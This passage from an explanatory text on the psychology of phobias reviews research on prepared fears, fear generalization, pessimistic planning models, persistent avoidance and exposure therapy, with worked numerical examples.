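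Twenty-two monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session included 12 one-minute scenes of the filmed monkey acting afraid, mixed with short scenes of it calmly reaching over a wooden block for food. Before and after the sessions, Cook and Mineka put food behind a toy snake or artificial flowers and timed how long each observer took to reach for it, up to 60 seconds. They also counted signs of disturbance such as grimacing, clutching the cage and retreating.

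Neither group of monkeys was afraid at the start. By the end, those that had watched the snake film took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and showed more disturbance. Those that had watched the flower film still reached quickly over flowers. In a second experiment with 20 monkeys, observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

Cook and Mineka had already used the same filmed images as signals for food, and monkeys learned about flowers at much the same rate as about snakes. This suggests that flowers are not simply harder to notice or remember. The crocodile films controlled for the possibility that watching any frightened monkey makes an observer jumpy, and so more reactive to a snake. Every observer saw both toys and the same amount of fear, and only the pairing differed, so general jumpiness should have made both groups afraid of the crocodile.

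These monkeys also learned their intense fear fairly fast. On a separate test, it had stopped growing by the end of the fourth session, after they had watched fear on a screen for at most 48 minutes. This isn't evidence that they learned from a single experience, though. The experiments also don't show how long the fear would have lasted if the monkeys had kept meeting harmless snakes.

### Do prepared fears last longer?

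Beginning in the mid-1970s, Arne Öhman and colleagues tested how long learned fears persist in people. They showed volunteers pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms, and followed the pictures with electric shocks. Then they stopped the shocks but kept showing the pictures, while measuring tiny changes in sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. The response to snakes and spiders persisted, while the response to flowers and mushrooms soon disappeared.

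Cook and Mineka list several weaknesses of these studies. The skin response may reflect attention as much as fear. It is also brief and mild, because researchers cannot ethically give volunteers a real phobia. And every volunteer had grown up hearing about snakes. *Resistance to Extinction of Fear-Relevant Stimuli* (Lovibond et al., 1993) examines a different explanation, selective sensitization, in which the threat of shock amplifies a wariness of snakes that people already have. The response may then last without any special association between snakes and shock. The crocodile films rule out this explanation for monkeys, but not for Öhman's volunteers.

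Later studies often failed to find the slower extinction. According to Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness Theory In Psychology*, a review by Åhs and colleagues covered 32 experiments, and in 22 of them the experimenters managed to extinguish the fear. This tally is a crude measure, since a small experiment can miss a real difference, but it is weak support for an effect that was supposed to distinguish prepared fears from others. Richard McNally, who reviewed the field in 2016, also called the evidence mixed. He thought the best-replicated effect was that people discriminate more sharply between a picture that signals shock and one that doesn't when the pictures show snakes or spiders.

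Laboratory results also count against the claim that prepared fears resist reasoning. Simply Psychology describes a 1986 experiment by Dawson and colleagues in which simple instructions quickly reduced responses to snakes and spiders. McNally and Reiss found in 1982 that volunteers could learn that a fear-relevant picture meant safety from shock as easily as they could learn it about a neutral one. These results show that preparedness alone doesn't make a response immune to information. But slightly sweaty palms at the sight of a photograph are a much milder response than a fear that keeps a patient out of a garden, so the results don't show that information would reduce a severe phobia.

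Of Seligman's four claims, selectivity has strong support, at least in monkeys, and fast learning has some. There is little evidence that preparedness makes fears slow to extinguish or resistant to reason. Phobias can last for decades, but this may be partly because people avoid what they fear.

### Fears without a lesson

Preparedness theory still assumes that people learn the fear from some event, but many people with phobias remember none. Ross Menzies and J. C. Clarke questioned 148 people who had sought treatment for a fear of heights and could trace only 11% of the cases to direct conditioning, or learning the fear from a painful or frightening event at a height. In 56%, the fear had either always been there or followed a trauma from which the person learned no link between heights and harm. *Non-associative fear acquisition* (Poulton and Menzies, 2002) reviews this and similar studies.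 Across four studies of spider fear, only 3 of 228 people had a relevant history of direct conditioning.

Adults may have forgotten what happened to them at age four. Menzies and Clarke therefore asked the parents of 50 children aged three to eight with a phobia of water how the fear began. One parent remembered a conditioning event, and 13 described occasions when the child might have learned the fear by watching someone else. Another 28 said the child had been afraid from the first contact with water. Parents also forget, and may not have been there, but they had much less time to forget than adults recalling their own childhood.

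Menzies and Clarke concluded that some fears develop without any bad experience. Most children become afraid of heights, water, strangers and separation as they mature, and later learn to stop being afraid. Psychologists call this the non-associative account, because the child doesn't have to associate the object with harm. Experience can still matter under this account. For instance, babies seem to need a short period of crawling, but not a fall, before they fear heights.

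A study in Dunedin, New Zealand, tested the idea using records of injuries and fears made as they occurred, rather than memories. Researchers there have followed about 1,000 people born in 1972 and 1973. If falls cause fear of heights, children who had serious falls before the age of nine should have been more afraid later. Richie Poulton and colleagues found no such link. Serious falls between five and nine were more common among those who had no fear of heights at 18, and nobody with a height phobia at 18 had suffered a serious fall before nine. By contrast, young people with more tooth decay by 15, who had presumably had more drilling, were almost five times as likely to fear the dentist at 18. The account predicts such a link for dangers too recent for an inborn fear of them to have evolved.

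Poulton and Menzies regard the result on falls as strong evidence against the theory that people learn to fear heights from bad experiences. The result does show that a height phobia can develop without a fall. But bold children climb more and so fall more, which could hide a real effect of falls on fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bold children start with a fear of 2 out of 10 and cautious children with 6, and that a fall adds 2. Bold children who fall end up at 4, still less afraid than cautious children who don't fall. Researchers would then find more falls among the less fearful children, even though every fall had increased fear.

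Graham Davey proposed in 1995 that inherited fear may not be needed to explain these phobias. In his account, people grow up with stories in which snakes bite and spiders poison, so they expect harm from them. This expectation makes them quick to connect a snake with a shock and slow to give up the connection. The theory fits Öhman's results about as well as preparedness does, but it explains Cook and Mineka's results much less well, because their monkeys could not have learned about snakes from stories.

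Babies have heard few stories, so their reactions help separate inborn fears from learned ones. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed films of snakes and other animals to infants of nine and ten months, who reacted no differently to the snakes. But infants between 7 and 18 months looked longer at a moving snake when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, which they did not do for other animals. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues later found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of snakes and spiders than at fish and flowers, which is a sign of arousal but not necessarily of fear. For snakes, at least, this looks more like a readiness to learn fear than an inborn fear. Heights may be different, and one account need not fit every phobia.

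### How much is inborn?

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary, so a simple estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations:

h² ≈ 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

For example, if a fear correlated at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, its heritability would be about 30%. In 2013 Van Houtem and colleagues combined the available twin studies and estimated that the most heritable type of fear was fear of animals, at about 45%, and the most heritable type of phobia was phobia of blood, injections and injury, at about 33%.

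Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so an estimate of one third for blood phobia doesn't mean that a third of the phobia is inborn. Genes give people two legs, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one through accident or illness. Likewise, if every human were born equally ready to fear snakes, that readiness would be entirely genetic but would add nothing to the estimate. A twin study from 2014 found that fears of different things share many of their risk factors, both genetic and environmental. The genetic differences between people may therefore mostly affect how prone they are to fear in general, while nearly everyone may share the readiness to fear snakes.

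Phobias are much rarer than an inborn readiness to fear would be. Surveys in 22 countries found that 7.4% of people had had a specific phobia at some point and 5.5% had had one in the past year. In the United States the lifetime figure is about 12.5%, and women have phobias about twice as often as men. Phobias of animals and heights are the most common. Phobias of animals and blood usually begin between the ages of 5 and 12, and those of situations such as flying usually begin in late adolescence or early adulthood. Ordinary fears are far more common than phobias. In some American surveys, about 70% of people report at least one unreasonable fear.

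Critics of the non-associative account have pressed exactly this point: if nearly every child fears heights, why do so few adults have a phobia of them? Poulton and Menzies answer that most children get used to heights through years of safe climbing, and that the fear persists or returns in three kinds of people. The Dunedin study offers some support for each:

- *Too little practice.* People who feared heights at 11 and 18 had had less contact with them up to the age of three, though they had done other outdoor activities as much as anyone.
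- *Slow adjustment.* People with a height phobia at 18 reacted more strongly to stress than those with a fear of dentists or no fear. Poulton and colleagues took this as a sign that they adjust slowly to what frightens them, but they measured it with a personality questionnaire and never tested adjustment itself.
- *Stress.* Among people who reported no fear of heights at 11, those who feared heights at 18 had been under more stress at 15. The same was not true of people who had come to fear the dentist.

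A toddler who is already frightened of heights will climb less, which could also explain the first finding. The third finding is harder to explain that way, and it has a parallel in animals. *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses* notes that chronic stress can cause disproportionate defensive reactions to harmless things.

The inborn part of a phobia seems to differ by type. The fear of heights or water may itself be inborn, and most children outgrow it. With snakes and spiders, people more likely inherit a readiness to learn the fear, which stays unused if they never have a bad encounter or see anyone else panic. The fear of dentists is probably learned, although a person may still inherit a general tendency to be afraid. In all three cases, whether a phobia develops depends heavily on how many safe encounters the person has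 had, and how early.

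## How does fear spread to harmless things?

Fear can spread from a danger to things that resemble it, or backwards along the steps that lead to it. After a terrier bites someone, that person may start to fear spaniels too, because they look something like terriers. The person may also start to avoid the park where dogs run loose, and later a street, only because it leads to the park. Psychologists use different experiments and models to study these two kinds of spread.

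### Measuring fear of lookalikes

A person's generalization gradient is the curve showing how their fear decreases as things become less similar to what they learned to fear. Many researchers measure it with a method that Lissek and colleagues introduced and *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning* describes. Participants first learn that a circle of one size, such as the largest, signals something unpleasant, such as a shock, and that the smallest is safe. They then see both circles mixed with others of intermediate size. The experimenter records how afraid they say they are, how much their skin sweats, or how hard they startle at a noise.

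In healthy people, fear falls steeply as the circles become less like the dangerous one. In people with panic disorder or generalized anxiety disorder (persistent worry about many things), it falls more gradually, in a nearly straight line, according to the summary of Lissek's work in *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*.

Researchers often reduce the shape of the curve to a single number. Suppose a participant rates the safe circle 2 and the dangerous one 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. The four circles between them get ratings of 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 5, which average 3.5. On a straight line from 2 to 8, those four would average 5. The difference, 1.5, is the linear deviation score, and a lower score means wider generalization. A participant whose ratings follow the straight line scores 0, but so does one who fears every circle equally and rates them all 7. For reasons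 like this, Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, recommend reporting the average level of fear and the gap between the dangerous and safe cues along with the shape of the curve.

### Mistaking a thing for the danger, or fearing it anyway

A person who has learned to fear terriers may fear a spaniel because they mistake it for a terrier, which is a failure of perception. They may also recognize the spaniel and fear it anyway, because the negative value they learned for terriers has transferred to it. Both produce a wide generalization gradient.

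Laufer, Israeli and Paz reported in 2016 that patients with anxiety were more likely than other people to mistake a new tone for one that had earlier signalled losing or winning money. This could be a perceptual error, but it could also reflect caution, since someone who is unsure whether two tones differ may treat them as the same to be safe.

Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, tried to separate the two. They showed 26 volunteers in a brain scanner flower-like shapes that differed only in spikiness. Two of the shapes were followed by a painful shock 80% of the time if the volunteer did nothing. A third shape, with a spikiness between those two, was safe. Pressing an "escape" button always prevented the shock, but every five presses added one shock at the end of the block. Another 482 people did the task online, where they lost 10 cents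 instead of getting a shock.

The task occasionally included lookalikes, harmless shapes slightly more or less spiky than a dangerous one. The day before, Norbury and colleagues had tested how well each scanner volunteer could tell such shapes apart, and they chose lookalikes that the volunteer could distinguish from the dangerous shape 75% of the time. In the test, volunteers saw the two shapes four seconds apart and received shocks for mistakes, so that it was about as hard as recognizing a shape during the task.

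The volunteers in the scanner pressed the button for 22% of lookalikes. This average doesn't settle the question, because people who confused the shapes a quarter of the time and feared nothing else would have pressed about as often. Norbury and colleagues therefore compared models of how the volunteers learned. In the simplest, each shape has its own value and the only generalization is confusion:

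V(lookalike) = 0.75 × V(lookalike's own) + 0.25 × V(dangerous shape)

In the others, each outcome also changes the values of all the other shapes, by a fraction G that shrinks with the difference in spikiness d:

G = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The width σ determines how far the change reaches. The model that best explained the choices included confusion and two widths, one for shocks and one for harmless outcomes. On a scale of spikiness from 0 to 1, the scanner group's average width was 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for harmless outcomes.

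Putting those averages into the formula shows that fear spread to lookalikes much more than relief did. A typical lookalike differed from the dangerous shape by 0.07. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and a first shock lowers the dangerous shape's value from 0 to −0.5. With confusion alone, the lookalike's value drops to −0.125, which isn't low enough to justify a press that counts as 0.2 of a shock. With value transfer, it drops to about −0.498, which is easily low enough. If the dangerous shape then appears without a shock, its own value recovers to −0.25, but the lookalike's rises by only about 0.01. The lookalike's value can still recover when the lookalike itself appears without a shock, provided the volunteer doesn't press.

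Volunteers also avoided lookalikes more when they fell on the side of a dangerous shape farther from the safe shape. This is a more direct sign of value transfer, because confusion alone would lead to equal avoidance on both sides.

In the online group, people with higher trait anxiety (a general tendency to feel anxious) had wider transfer from losses. The link was modest. Transfer was about 11% wider with a one-standard-deviation increase in anxiety, and about 23% narrower with the same increase in apathy. Norbury and colleagues did not test the online group's eyesight and could not control how far people sat from their screens. This group avoided 63% of lookalikes, and if its anxious members also saw the shapes less clearly, some of what the model measured as value transfer was confusion between shapes. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (Verra,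 Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) also favours the value account.

The two processes may not be fully separate in the brain. In some volunteers who had brain scans, the visual cortex began to respond to the lookalikes more as it did to the dangerous shapes. Those volunteers avoided the lookalikes more, and the next day they were worse at telling the shapes apart. Learning to fear one thing may therefore make it harder to tell apart from similar things, though this analysis was exploratory and the group as a whole got no worse.

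### When wide generalization makes sense

Some of the avoidance in this experiment was good judgement. Pressing carried a penalty equal to a fifth of a shock, and a dangerous shape gave a shock 80% of the time, so pressing was worthwhile whenever the chance that the shape was dangerous exceeded 25%. Each block of 38 displays had 20 dangerous shapes and only 8 lookalikes. Someone who knew that a shape was either dangerous or a lookalike, but not which, faced a 71% chance that it was dangerous and was right to press.

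The best width depends on how severe the harm is and how much the animal loses by avoiding it. Suppose a forager falls ill after eating a red berry. An identical berry is certain to be poisonous, and the chance halves with each step away from it in appearance. Skipping a berry does the forager 1 unit of harm through lost food, and being poisoned does 100. By the same rule as for the impala and the lion, the forager should skip any berry with more than a 1% chance of being poisonous, which means berries up to six steps away. If poisoning does 1,000 units of harm, the limit moves out to nine steps. If poisoning does 100 but food is so scarce that skipping a berry does 10, the limit moves in to three. Engineers also choose a width when they set how closely a situation must resemble a known danger before an agent avoids it, or when they train a language model to refuse harmful requests but not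 harmless ones that resemble them.

Having few examples is another good reason to generalize widely. A wolf attacks a deer at dusk, by running water, among willows. If each of the three is equally likely to be the sign of danger, an open ford at midday, which shares only the running water, has a one in three chance of being dangerous too. After a second attack, at noon among willows beside a still pool, the willows are the only feature common to both attacks. The deer should then stop fearing the ford, and if it doesn't, its fear is wider than its experience justifies.

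*Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* (Reinhart, Hutterer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that children aged eight to ten generalize fear more widely than adults. This may be because children have had fewer chances to learn which differences matter. But children also get better at telling cues apart as they grow up, so perception may account for some of the change.

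### Do wide gradients go with anxiety disorders?

*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022) combined 16 studies and found that, on average, fear generalized more strongly in 439 people with anxiety-related disorders, or similar symptoms, than in 428 comparison participants. It found no sign that the difference depended on the particular disorder. Reinhart and colleagues call the difference modest but consistent.

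The link looks much weaker when researchers try to predict a person's anxiety from their gradient. Stegmann and colleagues calculated five common measures of the gradient's shape for 1,175 healthy people and then for another 256. None of the measures was systematically related to scores on anxiety questionnaires. An earlier analysis of the same 1,175 people, *Individual differences in human fear generalization*, had sorted them into five typical patterns, and those with the broadest gradients were slightly more anxious. That difference disappeared when each person was scored individually.

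One possible reason is that the scores are unreliable. When Stegmann and colleagues compared the first half of the test with the second, the correlation for each measure of the gradient's shape was below 0.5 for ratings of fear and below 0.4 for sweating. Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation between generalization and anxiety is 0.3, and reliability over the whole test is 0.45 for the gradient and 0.9 for the questionnaire. The measured correlation would be about 0.3 × √(0.45 × 0.9) = 0.19, which should be easy to detect in 1,175 people. A true correlation of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.06 and could easily be missed. So a weak link may exist among healthy people, but a strong one is unlikely, at least for ratings.

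The average level of fear across all the cues was far more reliable, and for ratings it had a small but consistent correlation with anxiety in both groups. Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues (2023), in *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders*, similarly found that young patients had gradients much like those of healthy controls, but with higher responses throughout. Some anxious people may therefore react too strongly to everything without spreading their fear more widely than other people do, which would be a fault of weight rather than breadth in the terms used for the deer.

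It is also unclear whether a wide generalization gradient precedes a disorder or only accompanies it. In the studies that Reinhart and colleagues review, students who generalized more had more symptoms of anxiety six months later, and people who expected harm from cues resembling safe ones had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress after two years. A more recent study found no link between generalization and distress over six months. To help settle the question, Reinhart and colleagues are now retesting people who were healthy when first examined. The adults are being retested 3 to 12 years after that first examination.

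### Fearing the steps that lead to danger

None of these experiments explains why someone would avoid the street that leads to the park, and neither resemblance nor ordinary planning can explain it. If the person can turn back at the park gate, the street is safe, however dangerous the dogs are. *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) gives the example of pedestrians, who gain little extra protection from staying indoors because they can avoid cars by obeying traffic signals. The paper proposes that anxious people do not trust themselves to make the safe choice later.

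Their model changes one term in the usual calculation of value. A standard agent counts only the best action available at the next step, while a pessimistic one uses a mixture of the best and the worst:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × average over s′ of [w × max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) × min Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The maximum and minimum are over the actions a′ available in s′. At w = 1 the agent expects always to choose the best action, and at w = 0 it expects always to choose the worst.

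Imagine a path that ends at a cliff. Going over the edge is worth −10. At every bend before it, a walker can leave by a safe exit worth 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). With w = 0.5, the last bend is worth half of 0 plus half of −10, or −5. At the bend before that, the options are the exit at 0 and a walk on to a place worth −5, so it is worth −2.5. The one before that is worth −1.25. A walker who expects to choose well gives every bend a value of 0, because the exit is always there. The general formula is −10 × (1 − w)ⁿ for a bend n steps from the edge:

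| Weight on the best option (w) | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.08 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | −8 | −6.4 | −5.12 | −1.07 |

If there is a view worth 1 at the third bend from the edge, the pessimistic walker (w = 0.5) values going there at 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and stays away. A confident walker would enjoy the view and leave. The pessimistic walker would also have left, because the agent in the model always takes the action that looks best at the time. Its expectation of choosing badly later is therefore false.

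This pessimism is justified if the agent does make such mistakes. A walker who misses the exit one time in ten should use w = 0.9, which makes the last bend worth −1 and the third only −0.01. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* places the model among worst-case methods, which guard against the worst plausible future. But the formula is crude because it considers only the best and worst options. If the last bend had ten safe exits, a walker choosing at random would go over the edge one time in eleven, for an average of −0.91. With w = 0.5, the formula would still value that bend at −5.

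Zorowitz and colleagues show that the model reproduces several experimental results. In one task, people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it all if the balloon bursts. Anxious people cash out earlier, and so do pessimistic agents, because they don't expect to stop in time. But a person who hated losing would also cash out early. A task with virtual predators distinguishes the two explanations better. People with higher trait anxiety fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. A general dislike of being caught should have made them flee earlier from both.

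Most of this evidence predates the model, so fitting it is less impressive than predicting it would have been. Zorowitz and colleagues do make a new prediction. People usually prefer an option that gives them a further choice, even when that choice doesn't affect their chances of winning. Anxious people should show a weaker preference, or even the opposite one, because people who expect to choose badly should care less about having a choice. The model suits disorders dominated by worry about the future, such as generalized and social anxiety, but does not explain compulsions or the disturbed memories of post-traumatic stress.

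The same avoidance could arise if the walker trusts their own judgement but expects the path to crumble, or is unsure how near the edge is and assumes the worst. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that the behaviour would look much the same in each case, but a therapist would need to correct a different belief. Even after that belief is corrected, the walker may avoid the path for a while. If they have learned a low value for each bend, those values can remain and may take many more walks to correct.

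## Why does avoidance outlast the danger, and what ends it?

An animal that always avoids a place can't learn that the place has become safe, which is why the deer stayed away from the stream after the wolves had left. Psychologists in the mid-twentieth century struggled to explain why avoidance is rewarding at all, since nothing happens to an animal that successfully avoids a shock.

### Two-factor theory

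The behaviourists who dominated psychology at the time would not accept that an event that never happened could cause behaviour. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes how Orval Mowrer answered this objection with a two-step theory. First, Pavlovian learning makes a warning signal frightening. Then the animal stops the signal or gets farther away from it, and the relief from fear rewards the action. According to Mowrer, the animal is escaping from the signal, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

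The theory fitted the experiments of the day. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne, for example, trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a light warned of a coming shock, and the jump took the dogs away from the place they had learned to fear. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an odd result that the theory also fits. Rodents received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then stopped the shocks permanently and, at the same time, let the animals cross a barrier. Over the next 20 trials the animals crossed sooner and sooner, although there were no more shocks to avoid. Relief from fear would explain this, since crossing still took them away from a frightening place.

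Those rodents kept crossing for many trials, but after about 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. Crossing takes a little effort, which gives an animal some reason to delay, and if it delays long enough it learns that the shock no longer comes. Avoidance can end this way, at least when it is a nuisance and the animal has to decide afresh each time.

Mowrer's theory is less able to explain avoidance that continues after fear has faded. Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump at the sound of a buzzer, then played the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, a procedure that normally extinguishes fear. If fear was driving the jumps, the dogs should have stopped, but they kept jumping long after the shocks had ended. This is evidence against Mowrer only if the procedure did reduce the dogs' fear, but other results also challenge the theory. Rats can learn to avoid shocks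 that arrive at fixed intervals with no warning signal, so there is nothing obvious for them to escape from. A defender can reply that the passage of time is the signal, though this makes the theory much harder to test.

Relief may not always be necessary for learning to avoid, either. In their own experiment, Krypotos and colleagues taught volunteers that one shape predicted a shock and another did not. They then removed the electrodes and asked the volunteers to make quick movements towards or away from the shapes. The volunteers were faster to avoid the shape that had predicted shock, even though moving did not affect how long it stayed on the screen. Mowrer's first step seems to produce a tendency to avoid without the second.

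### An expectation that nothing tests

In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed an explanation for persistent avoidance that doesn't require fear. A trained dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. It prefers no shock, so it jumps, and it can do so calmly. Each jump confirms that jumping prevents the shock, but the dog never finds out whether staying would still bring one.

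Suppose a shock is worth −1, a jump is worth −0.05, and the dog values staying at −0.9 (these numbers are invented). When the experimenter switches off the shocks, jumping still brings the −0.05 the dog expected, so the dog learns nothing from it. Staying is now worth 0, but the dog's estimate remains at −0.9. If something held the dog in place once, a learning rate of 0.3 would raise the estimate only to −0.63, and the dog would still jump the next time it could. It would take nine stays without a shock before staying looked better than jumping.

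The two explanations are compatible. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that fear sometimes maintains avoidance and sometimes doesn't. Fear could start the avoidance, and an untested expectation could keep it going after the animal has calmed down.

### The hot stove effect

The same problem exists without fear or shocks. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the general problem after the stove. Any learner that repeats what has gone well and drops what has gone badly will be biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such a learner keeps trying the options it thinks are good, so it corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

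Suppose an option's results follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The option is worth taking, but its first result has a 42% chance of being negative, because 0 is only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean. A learner that judges the option by a negative first result and stops sampling never corrects its mistake. On average, learners that stop this way estimate the option's value at −0.73.

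More patience doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the learner keeps a running average of all its results and gives up when the average first drops below zero. The average tends to become more accurate with each result, but any result could also push it below zero, and about 75% of such learners eventually abandon the option.

The bias is strongest against options with variable results. If the mean stays at 0.2 but the standard deviation is only 0.1, the first result is negative 2% of the time. A learner can therefore appear risk-averse when it has no such preference and only stopped sampling too soon. Denrell and March make this argument about organizations as well as individuals, and find the same bias against new options.

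They also find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, as does a worse memory. Imagine a learner that starts with an optimistic estimate of 0.5 and moves it only a fifth of the way towards each result. Its estimate becomes negative after one try only if the result is below −2, which happens 1.4% of the time. But the slow learner also keeps trying options that really are bad. If the option's true mean is −0.2, a learner that takes its first result as its estimate drops the option after one try in 58% of cases, while the slow learner does so in fewer than 4%. When a bad result means an attack by a wolf, such persistence could be fatal. Some artificial agents use a different remedy and give extra value to options they know little about.

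Denrell extends the argument to learners that keep sampling an option they dislike, but less often. Someone who disliked their first party may still go to one a year, while a friend who enjoyed theirs goes every week. If both first impressions are wrong, the friend will find out much sooner because they go to more parties.

### Giving up rewards to avoid a fear cue

Psychologists call avoidance costly when it means giving up something valuable. Patients with anxiety disorders may differ from other people mainly in this kind of avoidance. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* (Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which patients avoided about as much as healthy people when avoiding lost them nothing. When approaching brought competing rewards, the healthy people avoided less, but the patients did not.

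Boschet and colleagues then tested how long healthy people would go on giving up rewards to avoid something harmless. Forty volunteers saw an orange triangle 12 times, and an unpleasant shock followed 9 of those times. They also saw a purple hexagon, which no shock followed. Another 40 volunteers saw the same shapes but heard a neutral tone instead of the shock. Everyone then made 324 choices between two options. The safe option paid 25 cents and never showed the triangle. The other paid between 28 and 250 cents (79 on average) and showed the triangle with a stated probability between 0 and 100%. There were no more shocks, but nobody told the volunteers this.

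Volunteers who had received shocks chose the better-paid option in 63.6% of trials, compared with 84.3% in the other group. The gap came from trials in which the triangle was fairly likely to appear. Avoidance declined with repetition, as the shocked group chose the better-paid option an estimated 54% of the time when each combination of reward and probability first appeared and 71% of the time when it appeared for the sixth and last time. One volunteer took the safe option every time.

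Boschet and colleagues also tracked the computer mouse as people moved it towards their choice. The probability of seeing the triangle began to affect the mouse's path about an eighth of a second before the size of the reward did, and its peak influence was more than three times as strong as the reward's. The probability's influence weakened only modestly in the second half of the task.

Most of the volunteers must have seen the triangle without a shock dozens of times, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why their avoidance was slow to change. However, the money was imaginary, and they had only a second and a half to choose once the better-paid option appeared, which may have favoured a quick reaction over a considered one.

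### Weight or learning?

A person might give up rewards in this way because they overestimate the danger or because they give a correct estimate too much weight. Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, designed a task to separate these explanations. In each of 200 trials, people chose between two pictures. One paid out more often but sometimes produced a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound, while the other never produced the sound. The probabilities drifted, so people had to keep learning them. Yamamori and colleagues tested 369 people and repeated the study with another 629.

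On average, people chose the riskier picture 52% of the time in both samples, but individuals ranged from almost never to almost always. Those who said afterwards that the task had made them more anxious chose it less often and so earned less. According to a model of their choices, this was because they gave the noise more weight relative to the money. They also seemed to learn about the noise slightly more slowly, but this did not explain their avoidance. The measure of learning speed was also unreliable, since a person's score on one occasion did not predict their score on another.

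The effect was small, with a correlation of roughly 0.13. Anxiety during the task predicted avoidance, but scores on a questionnaire about clinical anxiety did not. People also set the volume themselves, and when Yamamori and colleagues allowed for how unpleasant each person found the noise, the evidence that anxious people avoided more because they gave the noise more weight disappeared. The result therefore suggests that explanation but does not establish it. Giving the noise too much weight could also impair learning in this task, since someone who avoids the riskier picture has no way to notice when the noise has become rare.

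In *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026) removed that complication by giving people no way to avoid the threat. Volunteers used a smartphone app that showed two coloured circles, one of which usually came with a loud, unpleasant noise. Each time, they rated how strongly they expected the noise. After 24 trials and a ten-minute break, they saw 36 more circles with no noise. Kerr and colleagues estimated how quickly each of 145 people learned that one circle was dangerous, that the other was safe (safety learning), and later that the dangerous one had become safe (extinction).

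People with more severe anxiety were slower at both safety learning and extinction, with correlations of about −0.2, but they were no quicker to learn the danger. Among the 88 people who had followed the instructions most strictly, the correlations were about −0.3. Most of the link was not specific to anxiety. Higher depression scores were also associated with slower extinction, and in the full sample neither anxiety correlation persisted once Kerr and colleagues controlled for what anxiety and depression had in common.

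A difference in learning rate matters more outside the laboratory, where people can leave. Suppose two people each think a dog has a 0.75 probability of harming them. One has a learning rate of 0.3, and their estimate falls below 0.1 after 6 harmless meetings. The other has a rate of 0.15 and needs 13. The slower learner stays afraid for longer, and so is less likely to go through with the meetings they need.

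### Extinction and the return of fear

The simplest way to end avoidance is to arrange the harmless encounters that it prevents, a process called extinction. In the learning rule from the start of this topic, each harmless encounter moves the cue's value back towards zero, as if erasing the fear. But the fear often returns. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* notes that a cue can trigger fear again when a person meets it somewhere other than where extinction took place. Most researchers therefore think that extinction doesn't erase the first memory but adds a second, that the cue is harmless under certain conditions, which competes with it.

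According to one influential theory of extinction, people learn most when the outcome differs most from what they expected. This would explain why precautions can keep a fear from fading even when a person faces what they fear. Suppose a man who is afraid of dogs goes to the park only with an anxiety pill in his pocket. If dogs have a value of −0.8 for him and the pill adds 0.8, he expects 0 and gets 0, so the value of dogs stays at −0.8. If he leaves the pill at home, he expects −0.8 and gets 0, and with a learning rate of 0.3 a single visit raises the value of dogs to −0.56. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* suggests that something similar happened in its experiment, because participants could keep avoiding to some degree during extinction and credit their safety partly to that avoidance.

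### Exposure therapy and response prevention

Exposure therapy applies extinction by having patients face what they fear, repeatedly and usually in stages. It works well for specific phobias. In 1989 the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported that 90% of 20 patients were still much improved or fully recovered about four years after a single session of up to three hours. The study had no untreated group for comparison, and people who agree to such a session may be those most ready to change. Results across anxiety disorders are more modest. A 2015 review by Loerinc and colleagues found that about half of patients responded to cognitive behavioural therapy, which usually includes exposure.

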